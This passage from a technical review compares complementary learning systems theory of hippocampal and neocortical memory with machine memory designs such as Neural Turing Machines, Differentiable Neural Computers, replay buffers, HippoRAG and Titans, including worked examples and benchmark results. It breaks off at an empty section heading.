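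The neocortex also seems to start storing a memory before the hippocampus has finished. Genzel, Rossato and colleagues (2017), in *The Yin and Yang of Memory Consolidation*, trained animals to find a platform in a pool and then measured the activity of genes that neurons switch on soon after they are strongly active. The activity of these genes rose in parallel in the hippocampus and the cortex.

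In people, the evidence that memories shift from the hippocampus to the neocortex during sleep is mostly correlational. *Memory consolidation during sleep* describes a study in which volunteers learned the locations of objects, took a 90-minute nap and then recalled the locations in a brain scanner. Those who spent more time in slow-wave sleep remembered more, and their hippocampus was less active during recall. A transfer to the neocortex would produce this result, but so might more efficient retrieval within the hippocampus.

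### Switching memory cells on and off

An engram is the group of cells that change during learning and later contribute to recall. In 2012 Liu, Ramirez and colleagues engineered mice so that cells in the dentate gyrus that were active while the mice received electric shocks were tagged with a light-sensitive protein. When the researchers later put the mice in a harmless box and shone light on these cells, the mice froze as if afraid. Activating cells tagged in a place unconnected with the shocks did not have this effect. Activating the cells tagged during the shocks was therefore enough to trigger the fear response, which recordings alone could not have shown.

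Researchers have used similar methods to follow memories over time. Kitamura and colleagues reported in 2017 that a single learning session immediately created engram cells in the prefrontal cortex of mice. These cells matured over the following weeks with support from engram cells in the hippocampus, while the hippocampal cells gradually became silent. Park and Kaang describe related experiments in which destroying engram cells in either CA1 or the retrosplenial cortex, a region involved in spatial memory, prevented prefrontal engram cells from maturing. This is some of the best evidence that the hippocampus helps to establish memories in the neocortex. It also suggests that a memory trace forms in the neocortex at once but becomes usable only slowly.

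Silencing experiments complicate the claim that old memories no longer need the hippocampus. Park and Kaang cite work in which inhibiting CA1, part of the hippocampus, with light impaired fear memories more than six months old. In other experiments, activating tagged cells in the retrosplenial cortex produced recall that did not depend on hippocampal activity. These findings are compatible if old memories can be recalled in more than one way. An animal may normally use its hippocampus even though artificial stimulation can bypass it.

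Most of these studies measure how long a mouse freezes, which is a poor guide to what it remembers. The mouse may recognise a particular box, or it may have become wary of similar ones. Experiments on this distinction support pattern separation, since impairing it in the hippocampus makes animals more likely to extend a recent fear to similar places.

### Recordings from single human neurons

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in the medial temporal lobe to locate the source of epileptic seizures. In 2008, Gelbard-Sagiv and colleagues recorded individual neurons in 13 patients with such electrodes while the patients watched short film clips. Some neurons in the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex responded strongly to particular clips. When the patients later recalled the clips freely, the same neurons became active again shortly before the patients named the matching clip.

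Salehjahromi and colleagues discuss this result alongside recordings of neurons that begin to respond to a place after a patient learns to associate it with a person, sometimes after very few exposures. Other neurons respond only to a specific combination of elements within an episode. These recordings support the view that the human hippocampal system learns quickly and that stored information is reactivated at recall. But researchers have rarely been able to switch the recorded neurons on or off, so a cell that fires before a verbal report might help retrieve the memory, signal that it feels familiar or prepare the answer.

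CLS fits less easily with the finding that some neurons in the medial temporal lobe respond to one concept, such as a particular person, across very different pictures. If the same cells fire whenever that person appears, the codes for two dinners with her will overlap, which is the opposite of pattern separation. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, who led the discovery of these cells, argued in 2020 that the human hippocampus does not perform pattern separation. The evidence for and against pattern separation may come from different cells or subregions. The clearest evidence for it comes from the dentate gyrus, where only 1 to 2 per cent of cells are active at a time, but electrode recordings in patients rarely show whether a cell is in the dentate gyrus or a neighbouring region.

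### Fast learning in the neocortex, slower learning in the hippocampus

A 2007 experiment by Tse and colleagues provided the evidence for rapid learning outside the hippocampus that prompted part of the 2016 revision of CLS. Over several weeks, rats learned which flavour of food led to which location in an arena. This gave them a schema, an organised body of knowledge into which related facts can fit. The researchers then taught them two new flavour–location pairs in a single trial. The rats retained these memories if their hippocampus was removed two days after the trial, but not if it was removed three hours after.

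After the operation, the rats could not learn further pairs, even though they still had the schema. The schema shortened the time that new memories depended on the hippocampus from weeks to at most two days, but the rats still needed the hippocampus during learning. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that the neocortex always learns slowly than against a division of labour between the hippocampus and neocortex.

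A second complication concerns learning inside the hippocampus. People who watch a stream of shapes in which certain pairs always occur together become sensitive to the pairs within minutes. In the original CLS theory, extracting such regularities is the job of the neocortex, which needs far longer. In 2017 Schapiro and colleagues proposed a network model, C-HORSE, in which the hippocampus both stores individual episodes and extracts regularities across them, using a different pathway for each. The pathway for episodes runs from the entorhinal cortex through the dentate gyrus and CA3 to CA1, and learns quickly with sparse codes. The pathway for regularities is shorter, running directly from the entorhinal cortex to CA1, and learns more gradually with overlapping codes.

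Singh and Schapiro (2026), in *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus*, review the evidence for this account. CA1 responses preserve the similarity between inputs, while the dentate gyrus and CA3 make similar inputs distinct. In two studies, patients with amnesia performed at or near chance on tests of regularities that healthy people had learned. But a patient with damage only to the dentate gyrus succeeded at this kind of learning, as the model predicts if the shorter pathway is responsible. A study in mice found that CA1 contributed to the gradual updating of learned probabilities, while the dentate gyrus and CA3 did not.

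The model's developers wrote the review, but it includes results that do not fully fit the model. Brain-imaging studies of syllable sequences have found activity in other regions but not in the hippocampus. Patients with amnesia can still learn complex sequences of movements at above-chance levels, so other regions must contribute. The amnesia studies also tested people after the exposure had ended, so the patients may have learned the regularities and then forgotten them. Measuring reaction times during learning could distinguish forgetting from a failure to learn.

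If C-HORSE is correct, the computational division in CLS still holds, but the anatomical boundary is in a different place. The neocortex would also learn more slowly than either hippocampal pathway.

### Whether old episodes become independent

According to standard consolidation theory, even memories of particular events eventually stop depending on the hippocampus. Nadel and Moscovitch proposed an alternative, multiple trace theory, in which the hippocampus remains necessary for as long as a memory keeps its detail and context. The neocortex can learn the gist, so a patient with hippocampal damage may know that a wedding took place and who married whom but be unable to re-experience the day. According to indexing theory, a small group of hippocampal cells keeps a pointer to an old memory's content, which is stored in the neocortex.

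The dispute is hard to settle because each side can explain much of the other's evidence. Supporters of standard consolidation can attribute the loss of old memories to damage beyond the hippocampus, and supporters of multiple trace theory can attribute normal performance to tests that accept gist as detail. *Medial temporal lobe structures are needed to re-experience remote autobiographical memories* (2005) used tests that distinguished gist from detail in HM and a second patient, WR, and supported lasting dependence. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of human lesion studies, describes the impairment of vivid remote recall as widely accepted but cites researchers who disagree. Kirwan and colleagues' result is the main obstacle to settling the question, because they used the interview that critics had considered sensitive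 enough.

Sutherland rejects both theories. He finds that old and recent memories in rats are equally vulnerable, even under conditions where multiple trace theory predicts a gradient. He proposes a simpler alternative, that a memory of one learning episode that depends on the hippocampus at first will always depend on it.

Neuroscientists disagree about where CLS belongs in this dispute. Miller and colleagues group computational theories of episodic memory with standard consolidation, because on both views old memories stop depending on the hippocampus. Fontaine and Alexandre (2025), in *Semantic and episodic memories in a predictive coding model of the neocortex*, place CLS closer to multiple trace theory, arguing that a neocortex specialised for general knowledge would turn episodes into facts. The central claim of CLS about learning speeds is compatible with either reading.

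Fontaine and Alexandre also tested by simulation whether a network modelled on the neocortex could hold individual examples. In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of the layer below, and the network learns by reducing the errors in those predictions. If u is an image, φ the activity of the next layer and θ the connections between them, the error is

ξ = u − θφ.

The network first adjusts φ to find the best description of the current image, then adjusts θ to improve its later predictions. The model had 784 input units representing a relay in the thalamus, 35 middle-layer units representing the visual cortex, and two top units representing the entorhinal cortex. It learned images of handwritten 4s and 7s.

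After repeated training on 64 images, the network could fill in the bottom half of a training image from the top half. It was much worse at reconstructing images it had not seen, because it had overfitted to the 64. When Fontaine and Alexandre trained it on 10,097 images, it reconstructed new digits as well as familiar ones, but it could no longer recall particular examples accurately. The completed digits looked realistic, but some gained a horizontal bar that the originals lacked, because many 4s and 7s in the training set had one.

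The simulation shows how one slow learner can shift from remembering examples to knowing what examples are usually like, but it is limited evidence about the brain. Fontaine and Alexandre judged recall by inspecting ten images, used a slightly different learning procedure for the larger set and did not vary the size of the network. Size could matter a lot, because earlier predictive coding networks with 1,024 or 2,048 hidden units recalled all 50 of their training photographs when shown only an eighth of each. The neocortex is far larger than any of these networks, though it is also exposed to far more. Since the model contained no hippocampus, its failure with many examples does not show that adding one would solve the problem.

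### What an engineer copies

The best-supported claims of CLS are that learning new events quickly requires the hippocampus, that the dentate gyrus uses sparse coding, and that recall reactivates activity from the original experience. According to *Has the concept of systems consolidation outlived its usefulness*, all theories of memory include the ideas that the hippocampus binds together the neocortical cells active during an event and later serves as an index for reactivating them. The evidence that replay trains the neocortex is suggestive, and the strongest of it comes from fear memory in rodents. Researchers dispute both the claim that episodes eventually leave the hippocampus and the claim that only the neocortex learns general structure.

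An engineer who adds a store with fast writing, distinct codes and retrieval from partial cues is therefore copying a well-supported account of one hippocampal pathway. The design leaves out whatever the direct route to CA1 contributes. The engineer must also decide whether to delete old records once the slow weights have learned from them, as in standard consolidation theory, or keep them for as long as anyone may need the details, as in multiple trace theory. The brain evidence does not yet favour either theory clearly enough to settle this choice for a machine.

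## Networks that read and write a table of records

A digital computer keeps most of its data in a memory separate from its processor, where a program can read or replace individual items. In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) gave a neural network the same arrangement. A network called the controller takes the place of the processor, and the memory is a matrix in which each row holds one record. At every step, the controller takes in the current input and whatever it last read from the matrix, then produces an output and numbers that set where to read, where to write and what to write.

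### Finding a record by its content

A computer program reaches a row by its number. Gradient descent has trouble teaching a network to do this. A slight change to the weights usually leaves the chosen row the same and occasionally switches it to a different one, so there is no gradual improvement to follow. The Neural Turing Machine instead reads all the rows at once, in different proportions. Content-based addressing sets these proportions by comparing a query, q, with a key, kᵢ, for each record:

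w(i) = exp(β s(q, kᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(β s(q, kⱼ)), r = Σᵢ w(i)vᵢ.

Here s is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for codes that point the same way and 0 for orthogonal ones. The controller also outputs β, which sets how strongly the read favours the best match. The result, r, is a weighted average of the stored values. A transformer uses a similar softmax lookup to read its context window.

Suppose the table holds three records with the keys A = (1, 0), B = (0.8, 0.6) and C = (0, 1), and the values 1, 0 and 0. A and B are the inputs that interfered with each other in the two-weight unit. A query equal to A has similarities of 1, 0.8 and 0 to the three keys.

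| β | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Value read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Storing B did not damage the record for A, whereas learning B cut the two-weight unit's answer for A to 0.36. The overlap now causes errors only when the network reads, and a sharper lookup removes them. The lookup also works with imperfect cues. The query (1, 0.1) matches no key exactly, but with β at 50 the lookup puts 99.9 per cent of the weight on A. In the Neural Turing Machine each row serves as both key and value, so the controller can recover a whole record from an approximation of part of it.

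This serves the same function as pattern completion in the brain, but the brain probably does it by different steps. *The mechanisms for pattern completion and pattern separation in the hippocampus* (Rolls, 2013) sets out a theory in which CA3 is an attractor network, whose neurons excite one another until their activity settles into a stored pattern. The Neural Turing Machine instead compares the query with every row in a single calculation.

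### Writing, erasing and reusing rows

A write to the Neural Turing Machine's memory first erases part of each row and then adds new content:

M̃(i) = M(i)(1 − w(i)e), M′(i) = M̃(i) + w(i)a.

The controller outputs the erase vector e, with entries between 0 and 1, and the new content a. If a row's weight and every entry of e are 1, the new content completely replaces the old. Writing the same item twice therefore leaves a single copy, as it does under the delta rule. A blurred write, whose weight is spread over several rows, does more harm. With the weights for β = 10 in the table, trying to change A's value from 1 to 0 would leave it at 0.12 and erase 12 per cent of B's content.

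The controller can also move its focus from one row to the next. Graves and colleagues trained the machine to copy random sequences of up to 20 items, then tested it on longer ones. At 120 items it made a few small errors and one large one, duplicating an item and pushing all later items back by one place. The performance of a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with learned gates on its internal state, deteriorated rapidly beyond 20 items. The memory records showed that the machine wrote each item to the next row, then returned to the start and read the rows in order.

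Graves and colleagues compare their design with working memory, and cite a model of the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia that also gates information into slots. But they point out that this model lacked the sophisticated way of addressing memory contents that is central to their own. They took the memory's role from the brain and most of its mechanism from computers. The memory is also short-lived, since the experimenters reset it before every new sequence.

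The Differentiable Neural Computer (DNC) of 2016 added ways to manage the table. Every row has a usage score between 0 and 1, which rises when the controller writes there. After a read, the controller can lower the score to mark the row as free. *Partially Non-Recurrent Controllers for Memory-Augmented Neural Networks* (2018) gives the rule for finding space. It sorts the rows from least to most used and gives the row in position j the allocation weight

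a(j) = (1 − u(j)) × u(1) × u(2) × … × u(j − 1).

If three rows have usage scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, their weights are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.005, so nearly all the new content goes to the least-used row. Another gate blends these weights with a content lookup, which lets the controller update an existing record instead. *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers* (2019) describes how freeing a row lowers its usage score. The old content stays in the row until a later write replaces it.

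The DNC also records the order of its writes in a second matrix, L. The entry L(i, j) measures the degree to which row i was written immediately after row j. If the controller writes to row 3 and then row 7, L(7, 3) is close to 1. Multiplying L by a set of read weights focused on row 3 moves the focus to row 7, and multiplying by the transpose of L moves it back.

*Differentiable neural computers* (Wayne and Graves, 2016) describes a DNC that trained on randomly generated graphs and then answered questions about routes on the London Underground. Mental Floss reported in *Google Researchers Develop AI That Can Navigate the London Underground* that the DNC reached 98.8 per cent accuracy on such graph problems after about a million training examples. The best LSTM in the comparison averaged 37 per cent on the easiest graph task after almost two million examples.

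The original paper, *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*, likens the memory to a computer's random-access memory. It also compares the temporal links with a result from free recall, in which people study a list and then name its items in any order. People tend to recall the items in the order they saw them, an effect that depends on the hippocampus. *Differentiable Memory and the Brain* (2017) reports that a DNC trained on free recall was slightly better at the first and last items of a list, as people are, but over 5,000 trials the difference was almost negligible compared with the human one. This is evidence against a close match in behaviour, though the original comparison was about the order of recall, not which items people remember best. The mechanisms also differ. In the theory that the DNC paper cites, the items create a changing mental context that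 later guides recall, while the DNC records which row was written next.

*The Hippocampus*, an essay on networks inspired by that brain region, emphasises a further difference. The DNC can store a new fact in one step, but it must first learn how to use its memory through long training by gradient descent.

### Replay buffers and episodic control

Reinforcement learning trains an agent through rewards. The deep Q-network, which DeepMind researchers described in 2015, learned to play Atari video games by estimating how much future reward each action would bring. It kept its most recent million experiences in a replay buffer. Each entry recorded the screen, the agent's action, the reward that followed and the next screen. At each update, the training program drew 32 entries at random and adjusted the network's slow weights to fit them.

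Random draws break up long runs of similar frames and let the network learn from the same experience many times. In CLS theory, hippocampal replay has the same role. When the developers removed replay from the network, its average score on the game Breakout fell from about 317 to about 10. A later version, prioritised replay, draws surprising experiences more often, and Kumaran and colleagues propose that the hippocampus does much the same.

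Experience replay was not originally inspired by the brain, however. Long-Ji Lin introduced it in the early 1990s to get more learning out of each experience, before Wilson and McNaughton published their recordings from sleeping rats. The deep Q-network's developers later called it biologically inspired. The buffer also does only half of what the hippocampus does in CLS theory, because the agent cannot consult it when choosing an action. A single lucky discovery can therefore affect behaviour only through many small weight changes.

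Episodic control does the reverse. Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Episodic Control*, built an agent that stores the highest total reward it has ever obtained after taking an action a in a situation s:

Q(s, a) ← max(Q(s, a), R).

R is the total reward that followed the last time the agent took that action in that situation. In a familiar situation, the agent looks up the value of each action and takes the action with the highest. In a new situation, it estimates each action's value by averaging the values from the most similar stored situations (11 of them in the Atari experiments). When the table for an action reaches its limit of a million entries, each new entry replaces the least recently used one.

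This agent learned faster at first than the deep Q-network and other slow learners on all five Atari games. One reason may be that situations recur in these games, where between 10 and 60 per cent of those it met exactly matched a stored one. But it also learned quickly in three-dimensional mazes, where fewer than 0.1 per cent matched. Some slow learners eventually overtook it on two of the Atari games, and another overtook it in the simplest maze. The rule also has a weakness, which Blundell and colleagues acknowledge. If a gamble yields a reward of 100 once and nothing on the next hundred attempts, its stored value remains 100.

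This design borrows a broad division of labour from the brain, in which a fast system gives rough guidance while a slower one is still learning. Blundell and colleagues also propose a biological counterpart for each step. CA3 would retrieve the value of an action by pattern completion, and the hippocampus would assign a reward to earlier actions by replaying them in reverse. They knew of no experiment that had tested this use of reverse replay. The table and the search for similar entries are standard computing techniques.

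The agent also has only one of the two learning systems in CLS, because no slow learner evaluates actions alongside the table. *A Complementary Learning Systems Approach to Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) raises this objection and describes an agent with both. *Model-Based Episodic Memory Induces Dynamic Hybrid Controls* (2021) also combines a fast store of past episodes with slowly learned values. These hybrids are closer to CLS in overall organisation, although letting two systems choose actions together is not the same as using one to train the other.

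### Adding memory to language models

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, gives a language model access to documents it did not learn in training. In its basic form, a program divides the documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It converts a question in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers and puts their text in the model's context window, without changing the slow weights.

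Larimar, which IBM researchers introduced in 2024, stores facts in a fixed-size matrix. An encoder turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and a single least-squares calculation spreads this list across the matrix. When given a later query, Larimar combines the matrix's rows into a new list, which influences the language model's output. The same kind of calculation can remove a chosen fact. The developers reported accuracy similar to that of leading methods for editing facts, at 8 to 10 times the speed.

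Larimar takes its division between a fast episodic memory and a slow language model from CLS, but its least-squares method does not come from the brain. Every read combines the same rows of the memory matrix, so the matrix can exactly reproduce at most as many unrelated records as it has rows. In this respect Larimar is less like a database than like networks such as Titans and Hope, which keep information in weights that change during use.

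#### HippoRAG's graph

Plain retrieval works poorly when an answer depends on connecting passages. For example, a reader may ask which Stanford professor studies the neuroscience of Alzheimer's disease. If one passage places Thomas Südhof at Stanford and another describes his research, each matches only half of the question, and hundreds of others may match that half equally well. *HippoRAG* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with a design based on hippocampal indexing theory.

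A language model first reads every passage and extracts short statements, each made up of two noun phrases and the relation between them. The phrases become points in a graph, and the relations become links. The system also links phrases with similar meanings. Given a question, the language model picks out the named entities, such as "Stanford" and "Alzheimer's", and the system finds the points that match them most closely.

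An algorithm called Personalized PageRank then spreads probability from those points through the graph. Suppose Stanford links to four people, Alzheimer's links to four, and Südhof is the only person on both lists. A random walk starts from either point with equal chance and follows one link. It reaches Südhof with probability ½ × ¼ + ½ × ¼ = ¼, and each of the others with probability ⅛. The full algorithm takes many steps and sometimes returns to the starting points. The system then scores each passage based on the probability of the phrases it contains and gives the highest-scoring passages to the language model.

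Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 questions from each of three collections. The figures below are the percentages of necessary passages that appeared among the first five retrieved. The plain retriever is ColBERTv2, and the repeated searches use IRCoT, which alternates between retrieval and reasoning by a language model.

| Method | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
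|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 49.2 | 68.2 | 79.3 |
| HippoRAG | 51.9 | 89.1 | 77.7 |
| Repeated plain retrieval | 53.7 | 74.4 | 82.0 |
| Repeated retrieval with HippoRAG | 57.6 | 93.9 | 83.0 |

The large gain comes from one collection, 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions centre on named entities and so suit the graph. On MuSiQue the improvement is small, and on HotpotQA a single HippoRAG search does worse than plain retrieval. Repeating a plain search beats a single HippoRAG search on two of the three collections, but the HippoRAG search is 10 to 30 times cheaper and 6 to 13 times faster than the repeated one. Using HippoRAG within the repeated search improves the results on all three.

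The researchers also removed or replaced parts of the system to see which mattered. The full HippoRAG system averaged 72.9 per cent across the three collections. Without spreading probability through the graph, it averaged 56.2 per cent, below the 65.6 per cent for plain retrieval. Replacing the language model that built the graph with a specialised extraction program reduced HippoRAG's average to 58.4 per cent. Removing the links between similar phrases lowered it by only 2.4 points.

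Biological reasoning shaped one component of HippoRAG. Search engines usually give rare words more weight, which requires a count over the whole collection. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues considered it implausible for the brain to compute such a count at every recall, so they weighted each phrase by information available at its own point in the graph. Removing this weighting lowered scores by 2 points on average and had almost no effect on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Most of HippoRAG's benefit therefore comes from the graph search, which uses Personalized PageRank, a general method for ranking points in a network rather than a model of neurons.

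Indexing theory shaped the overall design of HippoRAG, which treats its language model as the neocortex and its graph as the hippocampus. However, the graph points to passages in a separate collection of text, while the theory would require it to point to something in the language model's weights. The model also reads a retrieved passage as new input, whereas in the theory the hippocampus restores cortical activity from the original experience.

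#### Later comparisons with ordinary retrieval

*From RAG to Memory* (2025), which introduces HippoRAG 2, reports that systems with added structure, such as graphs, did much worse than standard retrieval on simpler factual questions. It attributes some of the first HippoRAG's weakness to its focus on entities, which discards context both when it builds the graph and when it searches. HippoRAG 2 keeps more of the context and uses a language model to filter the statements it retrieves. It improved on a leading plain retriever by about 7 per cent on questions that require connecting facts. The advantage on such questions therefore held in a stronger comparison, but the original graph alone was not enough to produce it across other tasks.

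Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *CodaRAG* a further improvement over HippoRAG 2 of 7 to 10 percentage points in retrieval and 3 to 11 points in answer accuracy. Their main comparison contains two other graph systems but no plain retriever, so it cannot show how much the graph itself contributed. HippoRAG 2 remained more accurate at summarising.

Li and colleagues describe CodaRAG as inspired by CLS, and call one of its stages "knowledge consolidation". This stage merges entries such as "Google" and "Google Inc." into one point in the graph. In CLS theory, consolidation means transfer to a slow learner, which this stage does not do.

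### Notes kept by language-model agents

An agent that works over many sessions needs a record of its own history as well as a library of documents. In the Generative Agents simulation of 2023, each character stored its observations as timestamped sentences. The program chose what a character recalled by scoring each sentence on its recency, importance and relevance to the current situation. The language model also wrote general conclusions from groups of observations, and the program added them to the same store. These conclusions resemble semantic memory in content, but they were still stored as written records.

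*CraniMem* (2026) develops a size-limited memory store with a gate on what enters it, intended to keep an agent consistent over long tasks. It also cites an argument that agents should keep time-stamped experiences, linked by cause and effect, as well as the facts distilled from them. An agent that kept only the facts could not later check them against what happened.

The brain analogy mainly concerns how these systems divide work among their parts, and even that division is unsettled. Jia and colleagues match searchable documents and agents' notes to different brain regions, but a program may store both as text and retrieve both by the same similarity search. The choice of brain region reflects what the agent uses the records for, not how the memory works.

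A longer context window is the simplest alternative to an external memory store, since the model can then read the whole history. In 2025 the developers of Mem0, a selective memory system for agents, compared the two on conversations of about 26,000 tokens (words or word fragments). The model answered about 73 per cent of questions correctly with the full conversation and about 67 per cent with Mem0, but it responded much faster with Mem0. This result does not extend to collections too large for any context window, where some form of retrieval is unavoidable.

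### How the designs compare with CLS

According to complementary learning systems (CLS) theory, a memory system must keep similar experiences apart, recover a whole experience from part of it, forget selectively and train the slow-learning system.

| System | Keeps similar records apart | Completes from a partial cue | Forgets selectively | Trains slow weights with its records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
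| Neural Turing Machine | Yes, if its writes are sharp | Yes | Yes, through learned erasing | No |
| DNC | Yes, helped by allocation | Yes, and can follow the order of writes | Yes, through learned freeing and erasing | No |
| Replay buffer | Yes | No | No, it drops the oldest | Yes |
| Episodic control | Yes, but averages them for new situations | Only the value of an action | By time since last use | No |
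| Larimar | Partly, because records share rows | Yes | Yes, on instruction | No |
| HippoRAG | Passages yes, phrases no | Yes, through the graph | No | No |
| Agents' notes | Usually | Usually, by similarity of text | Depends on the design | Usually not |

In biological pattern separation, the dentate gyrus makes the codes for different memories less alike. Most of these systems instead give each record its own space in a table, so the codes can stay similar. Episodic control, for example, compresses screen images in a way that roughly preserves the distances between them, so similar images get similar codes. This helps it to generalise but also makes it more likely to retrieve the wrong record.

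When two passages mention the same person, HippoRAG connects both to the same node in its graph, and it needs that overlap to combine them. The graph therefore has more in common with the human neurons that respond to one person across many pictures than with the sparse codes of the dentate gyrus, although Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues argue that distinct noun phrases give HippoRAG finer pattern separation.

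The systems differ most clearly in the last column. Gradient descent trains the controllers of the Neural Turing Machine and DNC, but their stored records do not serve as later training examples. Only systems with a replay buffer routinely train their slow weights on what they have stored. An engineer could add this step to a retrieval system by training the language model on its stored passages, mixed with older material to limit interference. Without this step, deleting the database removes everything the model gained from a passage, even if the model has retrieved it a thousand times.

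## Networks whose memory weights change during use

A retrieval system can add a record without changing the network that reads it, whereas fast weights leave no separate record to inspect or delete. In the simplest version, fast weights form a single matrix. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) replaces the matrix with a small neural network that keeps training while the larger model around it processes input.

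"Titans: Learning to Memorize at Test Time" begins its argument for the design with human memory, which it describes as a group of connected systems, including short-term and long-term memory, that rely on different neural structures and can each work independently. It concludes that an effective artificial learner also needs distinct modules.

### How Titans stores and retrieves

Attention in Titans usually covers only a limited window of recent text, and Behrouz and colleagues call it short-term memory. The small network, which they call long-term memory, processes the whole sequence and changes its weights while doing so. "Persistent memory" is a set of learned vectors that the model places in front of every input. They hold knowledge about the task and stay fixed after training, so they are slow weights.

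Behrouz and colleagues tested several ways of combining these parts. In the version called memory as a context, the model cuts the text into segments. For each segment, it queries the small network, puts the persistent vectors and the retrieved information in front of the segment, and applies attention to all of it. The model then uses the output to update the small network. In the gated version, attention and the small network process the text in parallel, and a gate combines their outputs.

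The slow weights turn each input into a key k and a value v, as in a transformer. The small network, M, should return the value when it receives the key, so its loss is the squared error:

ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖².

After each input, the model updates M in two steps:

Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ.

The gradient, ∇ℓ, is the direction in which changing the memory's weights would increase the loss fastest, so subtracting it reduces the loss. The number θ sets the size of the new correction, η sets how much of the previous change carries over, and α sets how much of the old memory decays. The model calculates all three from the current input, so it can learn to clear the memory by setting α near 1, or to drop the carried-over change when the subject shifts. To read from M, the model runs a query through it without changing its weights.

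If M is a single matrix, the key has length 1, θ is ½ and there is no momentum or decay, these equations reduce to the delta rule. Titans adds both and, in most versions, uses more than one layer. Its designers built this inner gradient descent into the architecture, which affects whether it counts as mesa-optimisation.

### What "surprise" means in the update

Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient "momentary surprise" and the carried-over term "past surprise". They cite evidence that people better remember events that violate their expectations. They also suggest that a surprising moment holds people's attention for some time, so they remember what follows as well. The carried-over term is an attempt to reproduce this effect.

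A memory with a single weight, M, shows what the term does. Suppose the key and value are both 1 at every step, so the correct weight is 1 and the gradient is 2(M − 1). M and S start at 0, with θ = 0.25, η = 0.5 and α = 0.1.

| Step | Carried over, ηS | New correction, −θ∇ℓ | S | M after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.275 | 1.13 |
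| 4 | 0.1375 | −0.065 | 0.0725 | 1.09 |

By the third step the memory is almost correct, and the new correction is only 0.025. The carried-over change is ten times larger and pushes M past its target. Without the carried-over change, M would go 0.5, 0.7, 0.78 and never exceed 1. Such overshoot is typical of gradient descent with momentum, an old optimisation method in which each step continues part of the one before. Behrouz and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is similar to this method. If the same input continues, M settles at about 0.91 rather than 1 because the decay keeps removing part of the stored value.

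Momentum also does not reproduce the psychological account, in which a surprise helps a person remember what comes just after it. Suppose M is a single matrix, and a surprising input A comes just before an ordinary input B whose key is orthogonal to A's. The carried-over term is the gradient for A, so it further strengthens the memory of A and adds nothing to the memory of B. A trained model could still strengthen the memory of B by raising θ for inputs that follow a surprise.

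A shortcut that speeds up training weakens the comparison further. Titans divides the text into chunks and calculates every gradient in a chunk from the memory's weights at the start of that chunk. If three identical inputs fall in one chunk, Titans treats the third as just as surprising as the first. With the settings above, M would reach 1.96 at the third step.

Momentum improves the network's results, whatever it is called. When Behrouz and colleagues removed it from a version of the small network, perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 27.0 to 29.0. Accuracy on questions about long texts fell from 92.7 to 87.1 per cent. Removing the decay had similar effects. Removing persistent memory raised perplexity by only 0.6 and left long-text accuracy almost unchanged.

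### Results and an independent check

In their smallest published comparison, Behrouz and colleagues trained models with 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens and averaged their accuracy over eight tests of language and common-sense reasoning. The gated version of Titans scored 47.54 per cent. Gated DeltaNet, a fast-weight model that combines the delta rule with decay, scored 45.42, and the Transformer baseline scored 42.92.

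Part of this lead comes from attention, since gated Titans has attention as well as a changing memory, while Gated DeltaNet has no attention. The small network on its own averaged about 46.2. The comparison at 760 million parameters included a version of Gated DeltaNet with attention, which scored 51.5, against 52.5 for gated Titans. These are small models, and their scores barely differ on some tests. On WinoGrande, where each question has two possible answers, every model in the 340-million-parameter comparison scored between 49 and 53 per cent.

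The differences were much larger on long texts. In one test, the model had to find a number hidden in 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text, four times as long as the training sequences. Titans with memory as a context succeeded 97.4 per cent of the time, and the small network alone 80.2 per cent. None of the three other recurrent models tested exceeded 6 per cent.

This comparison did not include a transformer. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with three of the same authors, compared Titans with a transformer and trained every model from scratch on about 50 billion tokens. Titans, here without attention, again did well at finding a simple pass-key in 16,000 tokens, scoring 100 per cent to the transformer's 79.8. It did worse than the transformer at finding a number, scoring 75.4 per cent to 94.2. When the text contained several items under different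 keys, Titans scored 8.2 per cent and the transformer 61.4.

BABILong is a benchmark in which a model must combine facts scattered through a very long document. After fine-tuning on the task, a small Titans model outperformed much larger models, including GPT-4. But *Nested Learning* identifies the large models' scores as zero-shot, meaning that they had no such training, and acknowledges that small models can do much worse without it. The result therefore shows that a small network can learn to keep the facts a particular task needs, but not that Titans has a better general memory than GPT-4.

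For *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) built their own small version of Titans because the original code was unavailable and the description left several design choices open. On a task that required filling in hidden words in news articles, their model had an F1 score of 0.043, which combines precision and recall. It scored 0.040 without the changing memory, and an ordinary transformer scored 0.042. The memory helped more in predicting the next film a person would watch, where it raised a measure of how highly the model ranked the correct film from 0.34 to 0.44. A specialised transformer still scored slightly better.

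Di Nepi and colleagues traced much of the weakness to cutting the input into chunks. Attention could not connect items in different chunks, and the memory made up for only part of this loss. Larger chunks worked better but required more computation. The experiments support the claim that the memory carries useful information between chunks, but they were too small to confirm the original results on long documents.

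### Which brain system the "long-term" memory resembles

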